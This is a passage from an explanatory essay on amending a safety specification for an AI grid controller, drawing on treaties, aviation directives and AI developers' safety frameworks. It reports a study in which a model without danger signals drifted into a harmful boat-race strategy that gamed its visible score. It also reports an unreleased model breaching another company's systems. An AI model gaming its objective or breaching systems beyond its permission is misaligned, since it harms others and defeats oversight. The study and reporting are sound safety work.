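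Sometimes a newcomer brings more than it takes, for example by sharing a fixed cost. The natural test is then that no incumbent should end up worse off. In airport games, airlines that need runways of different lengths share the cost of one runway, much as districts might share a world model. *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* (Sonmez, 1993) shows that the nucleolus, a rule that minimizes the largest complaint of any group, passes this test in airport games but not in the wider class of convex games.

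Parties can also manipulate a rule by changing who counts as a party. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) describes agents who withdraw and hand their resources to someone else, or invite an outsider in to use some of them. Equal shares per district are open to this kind of manipulation. If one of the three original districts splits in two, each of the four resulting districts gets three interruptions, so the two halves together have six instead of four. Basing shares on the number of households would remove the incentive to split.

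### Keeping something in reserve

A group can re-divide what it shares to include a newcomer only if the existing members can give something back. In *No Agent Left Behind*, Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) study how to divide computing resources among users who arrive one by one, when the system can't take back what it has already handed out. They propose fairness properties for this setting and construct two mechanisms that provably satisfy some of them.

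If the three old districts had a permanent right to four interruptions each, none would be left for a fourth district. If they expected a fourth, they could take three each and reserve three for it. This would cost the old districts £30,000 a year in total, but the newcomer would gain £90,000 a year after joining. The reserve would therefore increase the total benefit if the newcomer was present for more than a third of the agreement's life.

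Since interruptions recur every year, the districts can do better by lending out the reserve one year at a time. They use all 12 until someone joins, knowing from the start that they will then go back to three each. But they may get used to four and resist when the newcomer claims its share.

Frequent arrivals may also force engineers to recheck the controller after every re-division. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* considers systems that can't disturb an incumbent every time someone arrives. Its algorithm for a single resource keeps shares reasonably equal even with far fewer disturbances than arrivals. Fairness declines only logarithmically with the longest stretch in which no share may change. This supports admitting new districts in batches, perhaps at scheduled reviews.

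### When someone takes a party's place

International law has rules for treaties whose parties have been replaced. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties* (1978), a former colony isn't bound by its former rulers' treaties just because those treaties once applied to its territory. It can still join most multilateral treaties by sending a notice, without the bargaining an ordinary newcomer would face. A notice isn't enough if the treaty has so few parties that any newcomer needs everyone's consent, as with the grid agreement.

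Under the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties, when states unite or part of a state breaks away, their treaties generally continue in force for the successors, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuing would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose or radically change how it operates. Former colonies, by contrast, don't have to take on the treaties that applied to their territory. The distinction makes some sense, because a colony usually had no part in making those treaties, though people in a breakaway region might say the same. The Convention took until 1996 to get the 15 parties it needed to enter into force, so it isn't strong evidence of what most states accept.

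Two of the Convention's other rules would suit the grid well. An old state and its successor can't transfer obligations towards other countries just by agreeing between themselves. A succession doesn't in itself affect a territory's boundaries, or restrictions on its use that a treaty attaches to the territory itself.

Under company law, whether a successor takes on a company's obligations usually depends on the form of the deal. After a merger, the surviving company generally takes on the obligations of both firms. A company that only buys assets generally doesn't take on the seller's obligations unless it agrees to, though courts make exceptions, for example when the sale is a way to escape creditors. If the battery owners went bankrupt, a buyer could therefore end up with the batteries but no duty to keep them below 45 °C.

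The grid agreement should attach the temperature limit to the batteries, so that nobody can connect them without accepting it. It should also require successors to share their predecessor's votes. Otherwise, if the owners split into two companies and each appointed three delegates, they would have six votes out of 12 instead of three out of nine.

Replacing the AI model is different because the model isn't a party and has no obligations to pass on. The specification applies to whatever controls the batteries, so it covers the new model from the first day, but the old certificate doesn't carry over because it is a proof about the old model's policy. A new model may have the same name and better test results and still act unsafely in a situation where the old model was proven safe. If the engineers instead certified a separate component that overrides unsafe actions whatever the model proposes,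 they may be able to replace the model without losing the safety guarantee.

### People born under the agreement

In the essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people must obey their government because they consented to it. He argued that most governments began in conquest or usurpation. Staying in a country doesn't show consent either, since a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language has no real chance to leave. Hume compared the labourer to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by leaping into the sea. Hume thought people should obey because society can't survive without obedience. He thought they should keep their promises for the same kind of reason, so basing obedience on a promise adds nothing.

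Someone born in the city is like the man on the ship, because only moving away would free them from the controller. On Hume's account, they still shouldn't sabotage the batteries, because everyone needs a working grid. But that doesn't show they should be content with the terms, since an agreement could give the city the worst of every trade-off and still be better than blackouts.

In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson begins from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it while they are alive. He argues that landowners can't bind their land after death, because they could then spend several generations' income in advance. A society has only the rights of its members, so it can't bind later generations either.

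Jefferson then imagined a whole generation that came of age together and died together, and concluded that its laws would die with it. Real generations overlap, so he calculated how long it would take for most of the adults alive when a law was made to die. Using Buffon's mortality tables, he got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Hume had earlier imagined generations replacing each other all at once, like silkworms, but drew the opposite conclusion. Because people are in fact born and die every hour, he argued, the young have to accept the existing constitution. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of Jefferson's letter was commonplace at the time.

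The figure of 19 years is open to question because it counts every adult who was alive when the law was made, including those who opposed it. If 60% supported the law, and its supporters and opponents died at the same steady rate, living supporters would be a minority of adults after little more than six years. People also move, and if a tenth of the city's residents left and were replaced every year, most of the original residents would be gone within seven years.

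Jefferson's argument against relying on repeal is better. He wrote that a majority may fail to repeal a law it wants gone, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. The power to repeal a law may therefore not leave a generation as free as an expiry date would, though in theory it should. The grid agreement's seven-vote threshold deliberately creates the same obstacle to repeal.

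Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living also inherit improvements, which carry an obligation. A debt taken on to repel an invasion may benefit people not yet born. Madison's test was that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits. A loan for batteries that last 15 years would pass if the residents repaid it over that period, but probably not if repayments went on for 30.

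Madison also feared that a government that had to be actively renewed might lapse altogether on its expiry date, and that property would lose value as the date approached. The only solution he saw was tacit assent, where people who don't object count as agreeing. Without it, he argued, each time a new member joined, either everyone would have to approve every law again or the newcomer would have to expressly accept majority rule.

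Hume's ship is a good reply to tacit assent, because silence means little when objecting is useless or leaving is ruinous. Madison himself called the doctrine dangerous in practice and hoped wise plans of government could remedy it. One possible remedy is to let the protection around a term expire but keep the term. The 45 °C limit would stay in force, but after 20 years five delegates could change it instead of seven. This avoids Madison's gap and makes Jefferson's repeal easier. The owners would be worse off, since the operator and the city could then outvote them.

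John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what people would agree to save for their successors if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He later described the answer as the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. Each generation should save enough to establish and maintain just institutions, but need not keep adding wealth once these are secure. People who didn't know whether they would enjoy cheap power from hot batteries or have to replace the worn-out cells would probably want their predecessors to have left them a replacement fund and a working amendment procedure. But the principle doesn't give an exact rate of saving, so it can't determine how large the fund should be.

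### Votes for people not yet born

The agreement could give someone the job of speaking for future residents. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and makes recommendations but can't veto their decisions. On the grid, a person in this role could ask for forecasts of battery wear beyond the current delegates' terms and object when a proposal moves costs into the future.

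A proxy for people not yet born can't find out what they will want, and they can't dismiss a proxy who serves them badly. The proxy's approval is therefore a present-day judgement about their interests rather than their consent, and whoever appoints the proxy will influence that judgement.

Reserved votes also change the balance of power among the current parties. If two proxies joined the nine delegates and amendments still needed seven votes, the operator and the city could pass an amendment over the owners' objection with one proxy's vote. Raising the threshold to nine out of 11 would restore the owners' ability to block amendments. The two proxies could then block an amendment only with at least one delegate's support.

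A proxy's veto would be most useful against changes that later residents couldn't reverse, such as destroying the amendment keys. It would be less useful against raising a temperature limit, which they could lower again if it turned out to be too high.

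## Revising limits when a new hazard is discovered

Suppose engineers on the invented grid find evidence that ageing batteries can catch fire above 42 °C. The specification allows 45 °C, and the owners propose a new limit of 40 °C. Before the delegates vote, the engineers should work out why nobody noticed the danger earlier, because a lower limit may be the wrong fix or an incomplete one.

### Finding the gap

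The gap could be in the world model, in the specification's list of terms, or in the number attached to one of those terms.

| Where the gap is | On the grid | What happens to the certificate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The model has no battery fires in it | It stays valid but doesn't cover fires | Add fires to the model and run the verifier again |
| List of terms | The model predicts fires, but no term limits them | It stays valid even if the controller causes fires | Agree on a new term |
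| Number | The parties chose 45 °C to prevent fires, based on tests of new cells | It stays valid but proves only that the cells stay below 45 °C | Agree on a lower number |

Correcting the world model can be enough, without changing the specification. Suppose a battery fire can also cause a long outage, and in the corrected model the probability of that is up to 0.7 in 1,000 a year. Adding the certified 0.4 for all other causes gives 1.1, which is over the agreed limit of 1 in 1,000. The controller then loses its certificate under terms everyone has already accepted, without a vote. But if fires injure people without causing long outages, the verifier won't count those injuries until the parties add a term for them.

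The grid's world model leaves out fires, and its 45 °C limit was a compromise over battery wear. Lowering the limit to 40 °C would probably make fires less likely, but the verifier couldn't show by how much. The new limit also wouldn't stop the controller from charging a damaged cell so fast that it catches fire at 35 °C.

A crash in November 2025 shows how people can know about a fault and still miss the hazard it creates. An engine came off a UPS cargo plane during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and 15 people died. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of a bearing in the engine mount years earlier. UPS told investigators it never required them because Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure wouldn't endanger the flight. Officials from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)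 have since acknowledged that they didn't realise such a failure could break the lugs that hold the engine to the wing.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Testing old batteries could take months. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the hazard is real, and that if it is, keeping the 45 °C limit for the next 90 days will cause a fire that costs £100 million. A temporary limit of 40 °C would prevent the fire and cost £0.5 million in lost battery capacity. The expected loss without it is 0.02 × £100 million = £2 million, so the temporary limit is worth adopting, as it would be at any probability above 0.5%.

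The engineers should first check how the lower limit would affect the lights, because cooler batteries deliver less power. If a temporary limit pushed the risk of a long outage above 1 in 1,000, it would break one term to protect against a hazard that may not exist.

The party that pays for the limit shouldn't decide whether to impose it. If the operator bore the whole £0.5 million but only £20 million of the cost of a fire, it would expect to save just £0.4 million and would refuse. The owners, who would pay nothing, might impose the limit on a one-in-a-million suspicion. An independent safety officer, appointed jointly by the operator, the city and the owners, would be a better choice. The officer should only be able to tighten limits, and only to levels for which engineers have already certified a fallback controller. (A controller that is running cells at 44 °C also needs a safe way to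 cool them down.)

The parties can decide in advance which evidence will end the limit. Say a laboratory test detects the hazard 90% of the time if it is real, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't. After a positive result, the probability that the hazard is real is

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 27\%$$

After a negative result, the probability that the hazard is real is about 0.2%. If another 90 days would carry the same costs and risks as the first, the break-even probability is still 0.5%. A positive result should therefore keep the limit in force until the delegates vote on a permanent one, and a negative result should end it. A test that detected the hazard only 60% of the time would be too weak to justify ending the limit, because the probability after a negative result would be about 0.9%, which is above the break-even point. With the same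 rate of false alarms, the test has to detect at least 77% of real hazards to bring that probability down to 0.5%.

If the test isn't finished after 90 days, the officer shouldn't be able to renew the limit alone, because repeated renewals could make a temporary limit permanent without the seven votes a permanent limit requires. Requiring five votes for a single extension seems a reasonable compromise.

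### Grounding aircraft first and consulting later

Aviation regulators have a power much like the safety officer's, and they use it often. They can issue an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order about a type of aircraft or part. Under the US regulations in *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and that condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design.

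The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three ways to issue a directive, depending on urgency. Normally, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. If owners have to fix the problem in less than 60 days, it can issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. If they have to act immediately, it sends an emergency directive to all known owners and operators. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that this directive binds only those who receive it until the agency publishes it for everyone.

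The FAA sent such an order on 8 November 2025, after an MD-11 crashed in Louisville. It grounded every MD-11 until the owner had carried out an approved inspection and any repairs. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) counts 109 affected aircraft on the US register. Investigators didn't yet know why the engine had come off, and the agency had no definitive data on what the inspections and repairs would cost, but it judged the danger severe enough to act. Six days later, the FAA (2025) extended the order to the MD-10 and DC-10. It did much the same in October 2026 with the Elixir, a French-built training aircraft, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Grounds Elixir Aircraft Following Fatal Accident*.

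The FAA called the MD-11 order an interim action but set no expiry date. Having no expiry date is a sensible default for an aircraft that may lose an engine, but it would be riskier on the grid, where the owners could be content to leave a "temporary" limit in place for years.

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dipped without a command from the pilots. Europe's regulator, EASA, attributes the problem to a software update in one of the aircraft's computers, and ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) adds that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to go back to an earlier version of the computer before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to get a plane to a workshop. EASA has since made this emergency order permanent.

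EASA consulted the public the following April and issued the permanent order in July. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) keeps the original requirements, clarifies which computers they apply to, and allows other replacements. The emergency order came 29 days after the incident, and getting the details right took another seven months. The grid's safety officer could likewise set a rough limit first and improve it after consultation.

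Aviation regulators get this power from legislation, so an airline can't refuse to be bound. The parties to an agreed specification would have to give their safety officer the same power before they knew which of them its use would hurt.

### Adjusting a treaty or amending it

Countries are reluctant to give others the power to bind them, but some treaties let a majority do so. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer, allows this for changes it calls adjustments. An adjustment can tighten the limits on a substance the Protocol already controls, or correct the substance's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage it does.

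Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, as published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, requires the treaty's secretariat to circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

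A two-thirds majority has always had to meet a further condition. At first, it had to represent at least half of the total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could together block a decision. According to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, a 1990 amendment replaced that condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

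Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed on both adjustments and an amendment. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the adjustments came into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment did not come into force until August 1992. The adjustments of December 1995 also took about eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

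The grid's tiers of amendment could use the same distinction. Lowering 45 °C to 40 °C or correcting a number in the world model would be an adjustment, while adding a term on fires would be an amendment. A new term warrants a slower procedure because it can impose duties that nobody had in mind when they signed. But the slowest procedure then applies to the hazards that took everyone by surprise, so those hazards most need a temporary limit.

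### Listing Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a surprise of this kind in 2018, when a Novichok nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury was fatal. The treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Novichoks weren't on Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with the strictest rules on declarations and inspections.

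A full amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been very hard to pass. Under Article XV, a majority of all parties must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every country that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Changing the lists of chemicals is easier. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates the proposal, and its Executive Council makes a recommendation. The recommendation stands unless a country objects within 90 days, in which case the annual conference of all parties decides.

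The dates of the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) show how long the revision process took.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's head completes the evaluation | 59 |
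| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| By about mid-April 2019 | One country objects | About 180 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the proposal | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The OPCW notifies all parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change binds all parties | 600 |

One country's objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. Without the objection, it could have taken effect after about 360 days. Sites that already worked with the chemicals but had never declared themselves then had until 2 October 2020 to do so.

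The parties used part of the delay to bargain. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that this proposal also met an objection. After talks with the three other countries, Russia dropped one group of chemicals from its list. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* reports that the conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, to spontaneous applause.

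Russia may have settled partly because the conference could have outvoted it. Two days later, the parties could not all agree on a budget, so they passed it by 106 votes to 19, more than the required two thirds of those voting. On the grid, a single party's objection could similarly send a proposal to a full vote instead of blocking it.

These were the first additions to the list since the treaty came into force more than two decades earlier, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list*. The countries could take their time because the ban on using the chemicals applied throughout, but the grid has no general ban on dangerous behaviour. If adopting a permanent limit took 600 days, a temporary limit that expired after 90 would leave the batteries unprotected for more than 500.

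### Drafting rules from danger signals

Someone also has to write the new rule, and AI systems may be able to help. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a language model can work out safety rules when it learns only that an action was dangerous, not why.

The model plans a series of moves in a small simulated world and sees its score, but not a second score that also counts harm. After each attempt, it learns which steps triggered a warning. After three attempts, it looks for patterns and rewrites its rules in plain English, up to a maximum of ten. Only these rules carry over to the next round. Gallego ran three rounds in each of five grid worlds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated everything three times. Five more scenarios, with five attempts per round, covered office tasks such as moving a database.

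In one grid world, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. That route has a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a short detour scores 43 on both. From the warnings alone, the model inferred that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north but safe from the west, and it took the detour. By the last round, Claude's median number of warnings was zero in all five grid worlds, and both models avoided every warning in the office tasks. Claude did less well in a world where a supervisor is sometimes absent. Gallego's text reports that Claude achieved the safe route's hidden score of 41 there, but the results table gives a median of 25.

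The warnings were essential, because when Gallego withheld them and let Claude reflect only on its visible score, Claude could get worse with practice. In a simulated boat race, it began with a safe strategy and a hidden score of 20. Within two rounds, its reflections had led it to go the wrong way round the track, and its hidden score fell to −10.

False alarms did less damage than one might expect. When half of all safe steps also set off a warning, Claude's average performance fell by 15%, although in the absent-supervisor world it fell by 59%. Gallego didn't test missed warnings but suspects they are a bigger problem. They certainly are on the grid, which had no fire monitoring.

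The method also learns only from dangers that the model has encountered. Training a controller on real battery fires would be too dangerous, so it would have to practise in a simulation. A simulation that used the grid's world model wouldn't contain any fires either. Laboratory tests and records of near misses would be a better source of warnings.

Rules need checking even when they work. In one grid world, a button stops anyone from interrupting the model. The model correctly learned to avoid the button, but its rule was only that "Cell B is a dangerous hazard", which would not help if the button were moved and renamed. On the power grid, a model might similarly propose a ban on afternoon charging at one battery site, when the real problem is old cells on hot days. The delegates should ask for the cause before they vote on the rule. Engineers would then have to translate the rule into formal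 terms and prove that the controller obeys it.

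## Deciding whether loosening should be harder than tightening

The safety officer on the invented grid can lower the temperature limit but not raise it. The delegates could apply the same idea to their own votes, for example by requiring five votes to tighten the specification and seven to loosen it.

One reason to make loosening harder than tightening is that some harms can't be undone. Suppose the operator wants to raise the limit from 45 °C to 47 °C, and engineers are 95% sure that this is safe. If they are right, the change is worth £1 million a year for ten years. If they are wrong, the heat will ruin batteries worth £50 million. Raising the limit now has an expected value of 0.95 × £10 million − 0.05 × £50 million = £7 million. If a free one-year test would settle the question, waiting for it would give up a year's gain but avoid the loss, for an expected value of 0.95 × £9 million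 = £8.55 million. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developing natural areas.

The argument depends on whether the harm is reversible, whether the limit is loosened or tightened. If engineers could spot the damage early and go back to 45 °C for £1 million, raising the limit immediately would be worth £9.45 million, more than waiting would be. Tightening the limit would deserve as much caution as an irreversible loosening if it made the owners scrap their older batteries.

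Loosening also tends to benefit a few people at the expense of many. Say a higher limit earns the operator £1 million a year and costs each of 50,000 households £30 a year, or £1.5 million in total. The operator can hire lawyers and engineers to argue for the change, while few residents will go to a meeting to save £30. A higher threshold for loosening partly offsets this imbalance. However, the gains from tightening can be concentrated too, since cooler batteries mainly benefit their owners.

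### When rivals don't follow

Competition can also lead companies to loosen safety limits, and two AI companies have publicly explained how it affected theirs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

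Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave three more reasons: the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

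The new policy relies more on nonbinding public goals and on regular risk reports. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Its board approves changes by the same procedure whether they loosen or tighten the policy. The closest the policy comes to making loosening harder is a promise to try not to make the public goals less ambitious simply because the company can't meet them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

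In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which would limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. Before lowering them, OpenAI must confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

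Those conditions are much better than a simple right to copy the least careful developer, but they still let small risks add up. If ten developers each added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, each might call its own share negligible, even though together they would add a full percentage point. The parties to a shared specification can count this total instead of looking only at each developer's share.

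AI companies sometimes tighten their safeguards despite competition. OpenAI did so in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early tests suggested that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had expected to finish the update before any model reached the critical level, but it placed Astra at that level under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. That timing is a good argument for having a quick way to tighten the written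 rules.

Both companies now favour common rules. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all relevant developers, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes shared safety standards. An agreed specification would stop its parties from undercutting one another, though firms outside the agreement could still pressure them all.

### Counting changes to published commitments

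Zhu's *Silent Revision*, from September 2026, is the best evidence on whether such documents loosen or tighten over time. Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Seven of them had published at least two labelled versions, which gave Zhu 12 pairs of consecutive versions to compare and 710 commitments in all. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequences.

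Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, developers weakened, removed or relocated 75%. The share is still 75% without the eight that survived only in another document or as recommendations. It falls to 70% without the 54 that were both strengthened and weakened, which Zhu counted as weakenings.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a tightening, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Developers loosened many of their old commitments while adding new ones, and the counts don't show whether the result was safer.

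Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu's lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the account didn't identify it at all. The strict measure also counts changes for which the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Both measures cover the 392 material changes in the eight pairs for which the developer published an account.

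| Changes with an account | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Weakenings | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthenings | 52% | 30% |

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears under the lenient measure. Developers mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed when it was a weakening. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, because people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe new safety measures.

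Longer explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the loss of the pause commitments at length, but 58 of 86 material changes were still silent under the strict measure. One of them dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of its latest revision had only 358 words and six items, yet its silent rate was the lowest of the eight, at 48%. OpenAI's clause about rivals counts as announced because, although the changelog only hints at it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) states plainly that the company may adjust its requirements.

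A Claude model coded the entries first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model then repeated the work three times, Zhu re-examined every disputed entry, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. These two models agreed closely with Zhu on the direction of changes, but their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The re-examination and a further check cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote some of the documents. Excluding Anthropic's documents lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

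These results are only indirect evidence about agreements, because each company can rewrite its framework without anyone else's consent. They indicate which changes developers make when nobody can stop them. On the grid, the owners might have blocked many of the same changes, or agreed to them only in exchange for something. Zhu also had no comparable set of documents from another industry, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

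### What goes wrong when tightening is easy

An asymmetric rule can leave outdated limits in place. If each delegate is independently right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, a good tightening has a 98% chance of getting five votes, and a good loosening has a 74% chance of getting seven. If one good proposal in each direction comes up every year and nobody retries a failed one, the delegates will pass about 20 tightenings and 15 loosenings in 20 years.

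Letting people try again mostly solves that problem, since a good loosening would need 1.4 attempts on average. But it doesn't help if the owners veto every loosening, however good the evidence, because they like cool batteries.

Tightening one limit can also make another risk worse. In 2005, the FAA decided not to require child seats for under-twos on planes, because the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. On the grid, a limit of 40 °C might raise the certified outage risk from 0.4 to 0.9 in 1,000 a year. That is still within the agreed limit of 1 in 1,000, so the change is formally a pure tightening, even though it leaves the city less protected against outages.

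A party could also use safety as an excuse to keep out a competitor. If another company wanted to connect batteries that run safely at 43 °C, the owners might claim that safety requires a 40 °C limit, which only their own cells can meet. With two allies, they would have the five votes needed. Requiring evidence of a hazard would make this harder, as would letting the newcomer prove that its cells are just as safe at 43 °C.

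An expiry date would solve much of this problem. A tightening that gets only five votes could lapse after two years unless seven delegates confirm it. If it lapsed, the limit would return to a level that seven delegates once approved, so a mistake or a manoeuvre against a rival wouldn't last. But the operator's three delegates could let a necessary limit lapse by refusing to confirm it. A test agreed in advance, like the one for the safety officer's temporary limits, would prevent this.

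### Laws against going backwards

Some environmental laws restrict loosening directly through non-regression clauses. Since 2016, French law has included the principle that environmental protection may only improve. In 2017, the country's highest administrative court relied on it to annul part of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure developments from environmental assessment. But the principle is in an ordinary law, so it binds ministers and not parliament. In 2020, parliament temporarily let sugar-beet growers use a group of pesticides that it had banned, and the Constitutional Council upheld the exemption.

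Under the trade agreement between the EU and the UK, neither side may weaken its environmental protection below the level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment between them. The clause covers the overall level of protection, so a government can replace one rule with another that protects people equally well.

The US Clean Water Act has a more detailed version, called an anti-backsliding rule. When a factory renews its permit to discharge wastewater, the new permit generally can't have looser limits than the old one. The exceptions include major alterations to the factory, events outside its control, and new information that would have justified a looser limit originally.

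This last approach would suit the grid best. A total ban on loosening would keep the 45 °C limit even if years of tests proved that 47 °C was harmless. A clause with exceptions would require the operator to show what had changed since the parties agreed on 45 °C. A new test result might qualify, but the fact that competitors run their batteries hotter wouldn't.

### Changes that go both ways

Suppose a mixed change gives the city a stricter outage limit of 0.5 in 1,000 and the operator a temperature limit of 47 °C. The change can go through an intermediate specification that permits only

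$$P(S)\cap P(S')$$

which are the behaviours that both the old specification $S$ and the new specification $S'$ allow. Here, that means an outage limit of 0.5 in 1,000 and a temperature limit of 45 °C. Moving to the intermediate specification is a tightening, and moving on from it to the new one is a loosening. Any mixed change splits up in this way, so nobody has to argue about whether it is "mostly" one or the other.

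Separate votes on the two steps could undo the bargain, because once the city had its stricter outage limit, its delegates could vote against 47 °C. It seems better to hold one vote on the whole package, under the rules for loosening. Zhu's coding rule is similarly cautious. An opponent could abuse the single vote by attaching a small loosening to a popular tightening, so delegates should remain free to propose the tightening alone.

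Fewer outages help the whole city, while hotter batteries endanger the people who live next to them. The operator might argue that the package should count as a tightening because it lowers the total risk, but that would hide who bears the risk.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a change loosens or tightens a specification. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of what would cross one of its thresholds. It later removed the number and kept only "substantially accelerating", after announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but without the number the threshold could be higher or lower than before. The grid's delegates should treat a change as a loosening unless someone can prove that the new text permits nothing the old text ruled out. A verifier may be able to check this if the specification is formal.

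### A procedure for the grid

The first step is to list every change. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu suggests that a redline, which marks every edit, would be enough. But in the one redlined revision Zhu traced, the markings and the company's explanations together didn't reveal the direction of two of the five material changes. The delegates should therefore get both a redline and a list of each change's direction.

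They can then apply different rules to different changes:

| Change | Votes | Evidence | Delay after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening for up to two years | 5 | Signs of a hazard, and a check of the effect on other risks | None, once a controller has a certificate for the new limit |
| Permanent tightening | 7 | Test results, and the same check | None, once a controller has a certificate for the new limit |
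| Loosening that the parties can reverse | 7 | New information or proof of an earlier mistake | 90 days |
| Loosening that could do permanent harm | 8 | The same, confirmed by two independent reports | One year |

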